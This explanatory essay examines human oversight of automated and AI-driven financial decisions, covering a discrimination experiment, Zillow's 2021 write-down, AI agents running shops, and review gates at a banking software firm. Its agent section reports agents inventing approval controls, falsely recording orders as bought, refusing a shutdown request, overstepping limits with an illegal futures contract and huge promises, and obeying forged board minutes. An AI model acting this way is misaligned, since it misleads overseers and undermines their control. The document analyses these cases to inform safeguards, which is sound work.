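Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can lead a reviewer to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The London trader's trust in the figure of −58,000,000 looks like an example, but one incident is not enough to distinguish automation bias from hurry, poor training or inattention. Experiments can distinguish these causes better because researchers can compare people who receive a machine's advice with similar people who do not.

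The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment of this kind with 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". In the lending version, each applicant received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. In the hiring version, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict which applicants would repay or perform well.

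Each professional chose between applicants in twelve pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant repaid more or solved more sums. There were three groups:

- 460 professionals decided without AI.
- 474 received advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 received advice from a "generic" model that used both, and that favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had affected the model's grade.

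The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, while those who used the generic model discriminated against women and Italian applicants. The generic model's bias therefore affected the final choices, even though the professionals had been warned about it and could overrule the model.

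They often went against the model, though. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model, and on average they earned no more than the group without AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, describes the professionals' behaviour better than automation bias does. But the results show some of both, since people ignored much of the useful advice and still absorbed part of the bias.

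The sums and repayments were simpler than in real work, and the models were trained on data from only 528 people. Reviewers at a bank would also know more about an applicant than six characteristics. Still, the participants did this sort of work for a living, and most researchers studying the subject would struggle to recruit as many.

The finding matters for approvals because a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose a machine makes a wrong decision with probability e. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong decisions, but also overturns a share w of the right ones. The error rate after review is:

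e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors but overturns 4% of the correct decisions, the overall error rate rises to 5.8%. The review may still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are much more expensive than the ones it introduces, as when the reviewer stops a fraudulent payment but occasionally delays a genuine one. A firm can't tell whether the review is worthwhile if it counts only the errors its reviewers catch.

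### Approving the actions of an AI agent

Approving an agent's proposed actions differs from choosing between two loan applicants. The agent may request approval many times an hour, and each request may concern one small step in a longer task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment that tested how well three permission designs prevented overreach, meaning actions that the task did not require. In one design, users wrote rules in advance for different kinds of consequence, such as the use of private data. Each rule could allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask the user at the time.

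Of the 140 rules users wrote, 114 required the agent to ask and only 26 settled the matter in advance. With this design, agents carried out 148 overreaching actions, and users had personally approved 133 of them, or 90%. This does not mean that users approved 90% of the requests they saw, because the figure covers only actions that were carried out. They still approved overreach more often than users of the other two designs, even on the same seven actions. This comparison is imperfect because users' rules also determined which requests they saw.

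The same experiment supports using hard limits. Banning the private-data actions outright would have blocked all the overreach of that kind without blocking anything the task needed. But in three other categories, necessary actions were mixed with unwanted ones, so a ban would have blocked useful work and blanket permission would have allowed the overreach. Those categories need a person's judgement or a narrower rule.

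People who use agents every day often stop reviewing what the agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files, and found that weaknesses in users' review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, because they could otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a user might approve a command to run a short program without seeing its instructions. People report problems more readily than uneventful sessions, so these numbers do not measure how often review fails. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that a user who keeps approving may be tired, and that designers should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants.

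*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a reviewer needs may lie outside the action on the screen. Suppose the insurer's invoice agent updates a supplier's bank details on Monday, then on Thursday asks to pay that supplier £7,600. A clerk who sees only Thursday's request has no reason to refuse it. The request should also show that the same agent changed the bank details on Monday, and on what evidence.

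The same paper cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software then carries out. This happened without AI in the Revlon payment, when the approvers thought they were authorising $7.8 million of interest and Flexcube sent about $900 million. Flexcube's manual explained which fields produced which result, and the same entries would produce the same result again. An AI agent, however, may take different steps to make the same payment each time, so the approval request should describe the effect, such as the amount, the recipient and whether the firm can reverse it. Software outside the agent's control should then block anything that differs from what the person approved.

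### False assurance, and the conditions for a useful review

Some critics argue that requiring human approval can make a firm less safe by giving false assurance. The maker may take less care because a checker will look at the entry, the checker may rely on the manager, and the manager sees that two people have already agreed. Executives then treat three approvals as strong evidence and see less need for a hard limit. Wei You Pan, an executive at the software company MongoDB, makes a milder version of this argument in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He writes that a human check is not enough by itself, and that a bank should be able to explain which risk each check reduces. His company probably benefits when banks automate more, but he still wants people to judge suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients.

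The Revlon payment partly supports the criticism. Three approvals provided little more protection than one because all three people misunderstood the same program. There is less evidence that the approvers relied on one another or took less care as a result. The problem in London was different, since PTE's prompts went to the person who had made the mistake.

Defenders of human review reply that it works when the reviewer has enough information, time, authority and incentive. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, considers human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. For example, a loan officer may know that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, while a model trained on account data could easily treat the drop as a sign of trouble.

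The Citigroup cases support the information condition most clearly. Flexcube's warning left out the amount, PTE buried its messages in a list, and the monitoring software hid most of the alerts. But having the information available is not enough, because the correct total of $196 billion was on the London trader's screen and the trader recognised the error only when a figure conflicted with a specific expectation. Reviewers are more likely to have such an expectation if they estimate the answer before they see the machine's.

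Time and authority are harder to assess. The trader had the authority to cancel the basket at 08:56 and did so 14 minutes later, which suggests that authority helps only once somebody has recognised a problem. Nobody could sensibly read 711 warnings before every trade, but a shorter list would have solved that more easily than extra time. The covering desk had little attention to spare when the alerts arrived because it had its own clients to deal with.

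Incentives can work against the purpose of the review. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned more for choosing applicants who repaid or performed well, and nothing for avoiding discrimination. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends both.

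The reply therefore holds for some reviews, but the four conditions don't require the reviewer to be independent of the original mistake. A fourth approver who had learned Flexcube from the same colleagues would probably have approved the Revlon payment too, even with plenty of time and a bonus for every error caught. Someone who knew nothing about Flexcube, but could compare Revlon's $7.8 million instruction with the total Citigroup was about to send, would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

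## Zillow, 2021: automated house buying and its write-down

Citigroup's staff found both of their errors within a day, but Zillow, an American property website, spent months of 2021 paying more for houses than it could expect to resell them for. A machine-learning model estimated each house's value, but managers decided how fast to buy and, according to shareholders who later sued, added several per cent to the offers. In November 2021 Zillow wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million and announced that it would close the house-buying business.

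Much of the detail about pricing comes from that lawsuit. Zillow agreed to settle in October 2026 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court has decided whether the shareholders' account is correct.

### How Zillow priced a house

Zillow earned most of its money from advertising and referral fees until April 2018, when it started Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from homeowners for cash. Zillow then repaired each house and tried to resell it quickly.

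The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2022) set out the original pricing procedure as the shareholders described it. It began with the Zestimate, the model's estimate of a house's current value, which was public on Zillow's website. If the owner asked for an offer, Zillow sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the estimate and recommended a value. Other models then predicted how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow made its offer.

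The expert could correct the model's assessment of the house's current condition, for example by noticing a damp basement. But a model predicted future prices after the expert had finished, and Zillow later blamed this step. In February 2021 Zillow also began basing initial offers in some markets directly on the Zestimate, without an expert, and presented this as a sign of confidence in the model.

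### Higher offers and faster buying

In 2019 Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, set a target of buying and selling 5,000 houses a month. By early 2021 Zillow was well behind. The shareholders alleged that it was missing its buying targets because its models had underestimated how quickly house prices were rising. In June Zillow released a new version of the Zestimate that used a neural network (a model that learns patterns from many examples) to react faster to the market.

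Zillow also started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up with its competitors. According to the shareholders, managers in the programme added "overlays" that raised offers above the figures from both the algorithm and the pricing analysts. Between about June and August, the increase averaged 4% to 8% across Zillow's markets, or $16,000 to $32,000 on a $400,000 house. Several former employees recalled overlays as large as $100,000. A later order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2024) describes increases of up to 7%.

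Zillow's lawyers accepted that the company did not rely solely on its algorithms, but argued that the overlays were no different from other adjustments to its pricing models. The shareholders argued that the overlays were human decisions, which Zillow had concealed by talking about better automation. On either account, people could still change the price. An analyst who valued a house at $390,000 instead of $400,000 would have lowered the starting point, but the overlay would still have been added. This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, since managers overrode the algorithms thousands of times, always to raise the price.

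Zillow bought an average of 1,823 houses a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays and 7,359 a quarter in the next three. The shareholders alleged that, to save money, Zillow also asked its contractors to renovate more houses for less pay, and that many contractors began to refuse the work. Houses that Zillow could not renovate piled up unsold.

### From a pause to a closure

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), a public radio station. On 18 October it announced that it would sign no more purchase contracts that year, blaming a backlog of renovations and a shortage of labour and supplies. Two weeks later, analysts at KeyBanc, an investment bank, reported that Zillow was listing many houses for less than it had paid. Bloomberg then reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion,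 or about $400,000 each.

On 2 November Zillow (2021) reported that it had written down the value of the houses in its accounts by about $304 million, because it had bought them for more than it now expected to get back. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on houses it still had to buy. It also announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut a quarter of its workforce of more than 6,400.

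The loss was material. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* reported that Zillow Offers lost $421 million before tax that quarter. Zillow's shares fell 32% in two days. But the company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, and its website business continued.

Zillow's expected fourth-quarter loss shows why a slow process can be difficult to stop. Zillow held about 9,800 houses and had contracts to buy another 8,200, RISMedia (2021) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. That loss comes to roughly $30,000 for each house under contract. Knight Capital lost more in 45 minutes than Zillow wrote down for the quarter, but Knight's losing trades stopped when its router did, while Zillow had already committed to thousands more bad purchases. A firm in this position should count both the houses it owns and those it has contracted to buy as exposure.

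### A small error across thousands of houses

Suppose a firm pays $400,000 for each house and overestimates what it will recover by an average of 3%, or $12,000. Over the number of houses Zillow bought in the third quarter, the loss is:

9,680 × $400,000 × 0.03 ≈ $116 million

None of these purchases would look like a mistake, because two competent valuers could easily disagree by 3%. If the firm overvalued some houses and undervalued others by the same amount, the errors would mostly cancel out, but if it overvalued houses on average, the total overpayment would grow with every purchase.

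Sellers can create such an overestimate even when the model is right on average. Imagine three identical houses, each worth $400,000, for which the firm offers $380,000, $400,000 and $420,000. The first owner will probably refuse and the other two may accept. If they do, the firm overpays by an average of $10,000 a house. A test on all three offers would find no bias, so the tester has to look separately at the offers that owners accepted.

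The firm doesn't see its losses until it resells the houses. If it buys 3,000 houses a month and takes four months to renovate and resell each one, it will have bought 12,000 before the first month's purchases sell at a loss. If it loses $12,000 on each house, it is already committed to losing $144 million. Every extra month of delay, perhaps because contractors are scarce, adds $36 million.

A house-buying firm's latest profit figures reflect houses it bought months earlier. In September 2021 Jeremy Wacksman, then Zillow's chief operating officer, told an investment conference that Zillow wanted its result per house to stay within a "guardrail" of plus or minus 200 basis points, or 2%. In the second quarter it had made 5.76%, much of which Wacksman attributed to rising house prices.

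Raising offers was an understandable response to that figure, since Zillow was earning more per house than it intended. But the figure was out of date, and by the time the effect of higher offers appeared in resales, Zillow had bought thousands more houses. Wacksman described the guardrail as a target range, not as a control that would stop purchases. If Zillow had treated it as such a control, a result nearly three times the upper limit would have prompted a review while results were still good, because an unexpectedly large profit can also be a sign of a bad forecast.

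### Which breaker could have tripped

A limit on single offers would have missed this kind of loss. If Zillow had blocked any offer more than 10% above the model's estimate, an overlay of 4% to 8% would still have passed. A 3% limit would have stopped the overlays, but also larger corrections that analysts had good reason to make for particular houses. If the model's estimate was itself too high, comparing the offer with it would not have revealed the error.

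A better measure would have been the average gap between what Zillow paid and an independent valuation made shortly afterwards. Suppose valuers assess 200 randomly chosen houses within two weeks of purchase, and the gaps typically vary by about 5%, or $20,000. Chance would normally move the average by only about:

$20,000 ÷ √200 ≈ $1,400

An average overpayment of $12,000 would be easy to detect. A breaker that paused new offers when the average gap passed 2%, or $8,000, could have tripped within weeks instead of months. The calculation assumes that the errors on different houses are unrelated, but houses in the same city share a market, so the firm would need samples from each city. The valuers would also need to work without seeing the Zestimate, or they may repeat its mistake. Even then, they could miss a coming slowdown in prices, because they would be judging what a house was worth that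 day.

Two simpler measures would have helped with that. Zillow could have tracked the share of unsold houses listed below their purchase price, which it could see before KeyBanc's analysts did. It could also have tracked the ratio of purchases to sales, which was about 3.2 in the third quarter. A growing business should expect a ratio above one, so this alone does not show a problem. But a cap on the ratio, agreed in advance, would have required a senior person's approval for further buying while renovations fell behind, and it requires no estimate of any house's value.

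The same measures would suit an AI agent that buys assets, since they depend on results, not on how the buyer makes decisions. Zillow's models only estimated prices, and people chose the target and the overlays. An agent with the same target and permission to adjust its own offers might have raised them without a meeting or a named project, which would make the change much harder for a reviewer to notice. A firm using such an agent should therefore record every adjustment separately from the model's estimate, and cap the average adjustment as well as the largest.

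### Why the houses lost money

Barton blamed forecasting, saying that house prices had proved far more unpredictable than Zillow expected. The company told investors that it could not forecast them "to a level of accuracy that makes this a safe business". Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, argued that the pandemic had broken economists' models. Zillow's forecasts do seem to have been poor, since they were too low in the spring. The later overestimate is harder to blame on the model, because by then the offers included overlays.

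The size of the write-down gives some support to the shareholders' explanation. Spread over the 9,680 houses bought that quarter, $304 million is about $31,400 a house, or nearly 8% of $400,000. That is close to the top of the alleged range for the overlays. The match is only suggestive, because Zillow may already have resold some of those houses and $400,000 is a rough average.

The pace of buying mattered at least as much. If Zillow had lost the same $31,400 on each house but bought only 1,823, its earlier quarterly average, the write-down would have been about $57 million. By this simple calculation, faster buying accounts for around four-fifths of the total. The two causes are hard to separate, since higher offers were one way to buy faster.

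A turning market probably contributed as well. Zillow's offers allowed for price changes before resale, so it could lose money even while prices rose, if they rose more slowly than it had predicted. Comparing its losses with those of its competitors Opendoor and Offerpad on houses bought in the same cities and months would help show whether the market or Zillow's own pricing was responsible, since similar losses would point to the market.

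Labour shortages explain the backlog better than the overpayment. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (Krechevsky, 2021) reports that revenue from the houses was $1.2 billion, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion, mainly because Zillow could not renovate and resell them quickly enough. Delay adds interest and upkeep costs, and exposes the firm to the market for longer. But most of the delayed sales should still have happened later, and a shortage of builders does not by itself make a house worth less than Zillow paid for it. The shareholders also alleged that Zillow had caused part of the shortage by paying its contractors less.

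The decision to buy faster seems to best explain the size of the loss, although the evidence for the overlays comes mostly from former employees quoted by one side. The weak forecasts and the cost of growth help explain why Zillow closed the business instead of shrinking it. In a statement quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, Zillow concluded that operating at the necessary scale would take too much capital and make its earnings too volatile.

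### The lawsuit against Zillow and its executives

Shareholders sued Zillow, Barton, Wacksman and Allen Parker, the chief financial officer, two weeks after the closure. They represented people who had bought Zillow's shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. They claimed that the executives had misled investors about how far Zillow relied on its improving algorithms, whether its savings on renovation would last, and whether customer demand explained its growth. In August, for example, Parker had linked the faster buying to progress in "strengthening our pricing models", without mentioning the overlays.

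Zillow replied that it had disclosed the risks of a new business that did not work out. It had told investors that it had made its offers stronger and was testing how sellers responded to different prices. Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow's SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026) reported that Zillow's lawyers later added that press and analysts' reports had quantified its forecasting difficulties seven times without moving the share price. Business groups supporting Zillow argued that when a company reports "progress" on a pricing model, a reasonable investor should understand that the model still has problems.

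Judge Thomas Zilly let most of the case continue in December 2022. At that stage he had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true. He found it plausible that the executives knew about the overlays, partly because Project Ketchup was prominent inside Zillow, which had promoted it to staff with T-shirts and ketchup-shaped water bottles. He dismissed the claim about Wacksman's guardrail remarks because the law protects some statements about the future.

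The judge allowed the shareholders to sue as a group in August 2024, and the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026. On 28 October Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash, of which insurance should cover about $48 million, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). A judge must still approve the settlement, which would avoid a trial set for September 2027. In its next results Zillow (2026) recorded a $165 million charge for the settlement, after insurance. Wacksman is now Zillow's chief executive.

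The settlement concerns what Zillow told investors. To win at trial, the shareholders would have had to prove, among other things, that a statement was misleading in an important way and that the speaker intended to deceive or was deliberately reckless. The claim that three executives were liable because they controlled Zillow also depended on the company having broken the law against such statements. Paying too much for houses breaks neither rule. The certifications that American executives sign for financial reporting also cover the accounts, not whether a firm offers sensible prices.

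Holding someone accountable for the model would have meant naming a person to explain why the offers were rising, who had approved the overlays, and what result would end them. One former employee called the vice president of product and engineering the architect of Project Ketchup, but designing the programme is different from answering for its losses. If Parker had told investors in August that managers were adding up to 8% to the offers, the shareholders would have had a much weaker case, but Zillow could still have gone on overpaying for houses.

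## AI agents given real money, 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent make the kind of buying and pricing decisions that Zillow's managers had made about houses, but for a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and offered discounts, and it lost money. Anthropic ran the shop with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, and both have described the agent's mistakes in unusual detail.

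### The first month of Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet where customers paid. Claudius was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's chart shows the shop's net value falling from about $1,000 to below $800, a loss of roughly a fifth.

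The agent could search the web, keep notes, chat with customers and change prices at the checkout. It ordered stock by email, but the emails went only to Andon Labs, whose staff acted as the wholesaler and filled the fridge. People therefore handled every stock purchase, but the agent could cut prices or promise discounts by itself.

Customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, soon talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods. After one customer asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes and sold them at a loss. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

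An employee told the agent that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Taking away its ability to issue codes would have stopped the discounts. The discounted goods had already gone to customers, so the experiment bore the loss.

### New procedures and a supervising agent

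Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did better in its second phase, when weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic moved the agent to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added more machines in San Francisco, New York and London. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and could collect a customer's money before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so it had to check with a person before each purchase.

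Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. The agent's prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the procedure, because the models and tools also changed and the employees had begun to tire of haggling.

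Anthropic also added a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets and announced that all financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. A reviewer who tracked only discounts would also have missed that it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it.

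Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started making money in spite of the supervisor. Both agents used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, much as Citibank's three approvers shared one misunderstanding of Flexcube. The supervisor also made mistakes. One of its messages gave a sales target of $15,000, sales so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The $63.55 error did no harm, but a firm that relies on a supervising agent's reports should have ordinary software recalculate the totals.

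The supervisor's most worrying approval was of an employee's proposal to fix a price in advance for onions to buy in January. The supervisor drafted a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260, under which the two sides would settle any difference from the market price in January. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the supervisor cancelled the plan before any money moved. An agent at a bank could make the same kind of mistake with a far larger contract. A list of permitted contract types, enforced by other software, would have blocked this one even if neither agent knew the law.

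### Fifty thousand dollars of credit for $1,000

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines that the company's AI agents ran in the offices of AI and related companies. Total sales were just over $14,000, and none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

The largest error began when an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 launched a "Happy Hour" and priced everything at $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck that a customer asked for. The agent also sold $50 of store credit for $1. When one customer asked for a thousand of these, it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

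The $49,000 that Andon Labs calls a direct loss is the face value of the credit. The actual cost would have depended on what the customer bought with it. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised during the Happy Hour would cost about $493,345, against $40 of revenue, but that is not a confirmed cash loss either.

After someone questioned whether the shop could afford the promotion, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs does not say how long this took. Cancelling probably reversed most of the damage because the shop had not delivered a Cybertruck or anything like it, though the customers lost their bargains. A financial firm would find it harder to withdraw a promise to a customer.

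By its own figures, the agent had about $1,001 in its account when it reported the problem, so it had promised goods worth almost 500 times its balance. A limit on payments would not have prevented this, because the agent had not yet paid for the goods. A firm also needs to limit what an agent can promise, including credits, refunds, discounts and contracts.

Andon Labs' staff read almost every conversation with customers, but the agents produced too much other text for people to check. Separate oversight agents looked for obvious misconduct in short, overlapping stretches of messages, so they often lacked the earlier context needed to tell whether a statement was true. Human reviewers stopped one email in which an agent, misled by a customer with an imaginary $1 million budget, tried to license algorithms from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

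The agents also invented controls. One, using OpenAI's GPT-5, said that its purchasing software filled an online shopping basket and then stopped so that a person could approve the order. When Andon Labs' staff asked for details, the agent gave the software's name and settings, but the software did not exist. Another agent made up a four-person pricing team and claimed that at least two members reviewed every price change. An auditor who asked either agent about its controls would have heard a convincing description of something like the maker-checker rule. Auditors should instead check the payment system's records for evidence of approval and ask the approvers themselves.

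The report also describes an occasion when staff, who handled refunds by hand, did not respond for more than half an hour while customers waited. With no human approver available, the supervising agent filled its records with meaningless notes and tasks about a "nuclear" payment crisis. An agent waiting for approval needs a fixed instruction, such as to hold the payment and contact a second named person.

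### Forged board papers at the Wall Street Journal

In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a vending machine run by an AI agent in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, a columnist who stocked the machine, described what happened in an article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The first version of the agent used the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and dealt with nearly 70 journalists. One journalist sent it more than 140 messages and persuaded it to give away its goods for a day. Another cited a fake company rule, and the agent set every price to zero.

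The agent also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. Within about a week it was more than $1,000 in the red. The journalists were causing the losses and could see them as they happened. They returned the PlayStation, which presumably recovered part of the money. Stern does not say who covered the rest.

Anthropic then ended the free offers by installing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the supervising agent. For a while the shop agent refused requests for lower prices. Then a journalist gave it a forged company document and forged board minutes suspending the supervisor's power to approve decisions. The shop agent passed these to the supervisor, which accepted them, and everything became free again.

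The supervisor's authority depended on a conversation that anyone in the newsroom could influence. A firm should keep the list of people who may approve payments in a system that the agent can't change, and ignore any document presented as an amendment to it. To Vima reports that the agents had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic gives its customers, and that the volume of messages may have made them lose track of their instructions.

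A later agent from Andon Labs, Vendo, resisted a similar trick when it rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the test, in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. But it lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they were not, and ordered everything the night before the event. Comparing its notes with the suppliers' confirmations would have revealed the problem sooner.

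Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. An agent should probably refuse that request from someone without authority. But it may also refuse a legitimate request, so a kill switch should cut off the agent's access to money directly instead of relying on the agent to comply.

### A shop with a company card

Andon Labs gave an agent much more freedom in April 2026, when the company opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent, Luna, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Luna, which runs on Claude, hired two employees and also found and paid the shop's decorators.

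The shop lost about $13,000 in its early weeks, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for the weekend. It calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even.

In September, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that just over $60,000 of the budget remained after five months. Sales had come to about $20,000, or roughly $130 a day. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, which probably hurt sales.

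The fall of almost $40,000 may understate the loss. If the sales revenue went back into the budget, Luna's total spending was just under $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500 and the AI model fees were about $20,000, which leaves only around $2,500 for stock, decorating and two people's wages, so Andon Labs was probably paying some costs separately.

No single purchase caused this loss. Andon Labs monitored the shop, bore the cost, and chose to let the experiment continue. It can resell unsold stock but cannot recover the rent or the model fees. It stepped in several times when the agent, Luna, failed to follow employment law. The employees work for Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay, so Luna's mistakes do not put their wages at risk.

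A Stockholm café run by an agent that uses Google's Gemini also struggled. It opened in mid-April 2026 and by May had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 of its original budget was left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Opening a café costs money whoever runs it, so a few weeks of losses are weak evidence of how well the agent manages one.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, is more positive about the original vending machine. He told Lichtenberg in June that after six months it was doing so well it had become "a bit boring". He doubted people could do much better. He gave no financial accounts to support this, and his company benefits from interest in such agents. But his claim is consistent with the improvement Anthropic reported in December, and he accepts that agents do better in simpler businesses.

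### The size of the losses

These losses are tiny compared with those from conventional automation. During its 2012 trading software failure, Knight Capital lost an average of $40,000 about every quarter of a second.

| Case | What made or priced the transactions | Loss | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Conventional software | More than $460 million | 45 minutes |
| Zillow, 2021 | A statistical model and managers | $304 million write-down | One quarter |
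| Citigroup in London, 2022 | A trader using conventional software | $48 million | One morning |
| Andon Market, 2026 | An AI agent | Almost $40,000 of its budget | Five months |
| Wall Street Journal, 2025 | An AI agent | More than $1,000 | About a week |

The difference mostly reflects how much money people gave the agents. Luna used up almost 40% of its budget in five months, which would be a disaster for most trading desks, but many new shops lose money at first. The journalists were also trying to make their agent fail. The experiments are better evidence of the kinds of mistake agents make than of how often an agent at a bank would make them.

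None of these operators is a regulated financial firm, so these cases don't show whether a bank, broker or insurer has suffered or disclosed a material loss caused by an AI agent. A lack of disclosures wouldn't show that those firms' agents are safe. A firm generally doesn't have to publish a loss just because an agent caused it, and it may describe a large one only as an operational error. It may report a near miss like the onion contract to a regulator, or to nobody outside the firm.

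The shops also provide little evidence about agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) expects agents to trade with one another through these wallets before they do so in regulated finance, because software can already control a wallet without opening a bank account or passing identity checks. Andon Labs' agent could cancel its Happy Hour orders before delivery, but if an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong wallet, the firm usually has to rely on the recipient to return it.

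## Zafin, 2026: review gates in an AI workflow at a banking software company

Zafin, a Toronto company that makes pricing software for banks, built a workflow in which people could check an AI agent's work at three points before it took effect. With the shop agents that Anthropic and Andon Labs ran, people usually noticed mistakes after the agents had acted. Zafin's agents changed software and made no payments. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* how the workflow handled 49 real requests. All six authors work for Zafin, and they studied the company's own platform, AIOS.

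### From a request to finished software

All 49 were enhancement requests, meaning requests for new or improved features that Zafin's developers would previously have built themselves. Thirty were for a program that applies pricing rules to hundreds of millions of bank accounts. The other 19 were for a program that bankers use to negotiate prices with clients.

A product manager started each request by describing the result in the customer's terms. The request entered AIOS in a structured form, and an agent planned the change, then wrote and tested the code. People could review the request, the plan, and the finished result, and could return the work to the agent at each of these gates. Suppose a bank wants to stop charging a monthly fee to customers under 25. Someone reading the request might ask what happens to a customer who turns 25 mid-month. Someone reading the plan might notice that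 it would change a rule that other accounts share. If they miss these problems, the last reviewer has to find them in finished code, where they are harder to see and take more work to fix.

Zafin fixed the order of the steps and the position of the review gates, but let the agent choose its own approach within each step. The agent could finish a step only by producing the evidence that step required, such as test results. Riskier work went through more reviews.

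Each agent had its own identity in the company's staff directory and could use only the tools and information its role required, an arrangement known as least privilege. A separate program limited which other systems a running agent could reach. Agents never shared a login, so Zafin could trace every action to one identity. But a regulator can't hold a login accountable, so a firm copying this design would still have to name a person to answer for each agent.

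Daya and colleagues compare their agents to human employees, with the same access controls and regular performance reviews. CNA reported that the Financial Stability Board had dropped a similar comparison, advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees", from its final guidance, and that the Board now warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The comparison is useful for setting permissions, but a reviewer shouldn't expect an agent to make the same mistakes as a new colleague.

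If a request was unclear, the agent could ask a question, and work paused until somebody answered. At Andon Labs, by contrast, a supervising agent that was waiting for staff filled its records with meaningless tasks. The pause helps only if the agent recognises that something is unclear, and an agent that confidently misreads "under 25" as "25 or under" won't ask.

AIOS kept the plan and the reasons for it, a transcript of each step, the tests, screenshots, a log of calls to other software, and the time of each decision at a gate. Staff could open any request and read the exact prompt and the model's reply.

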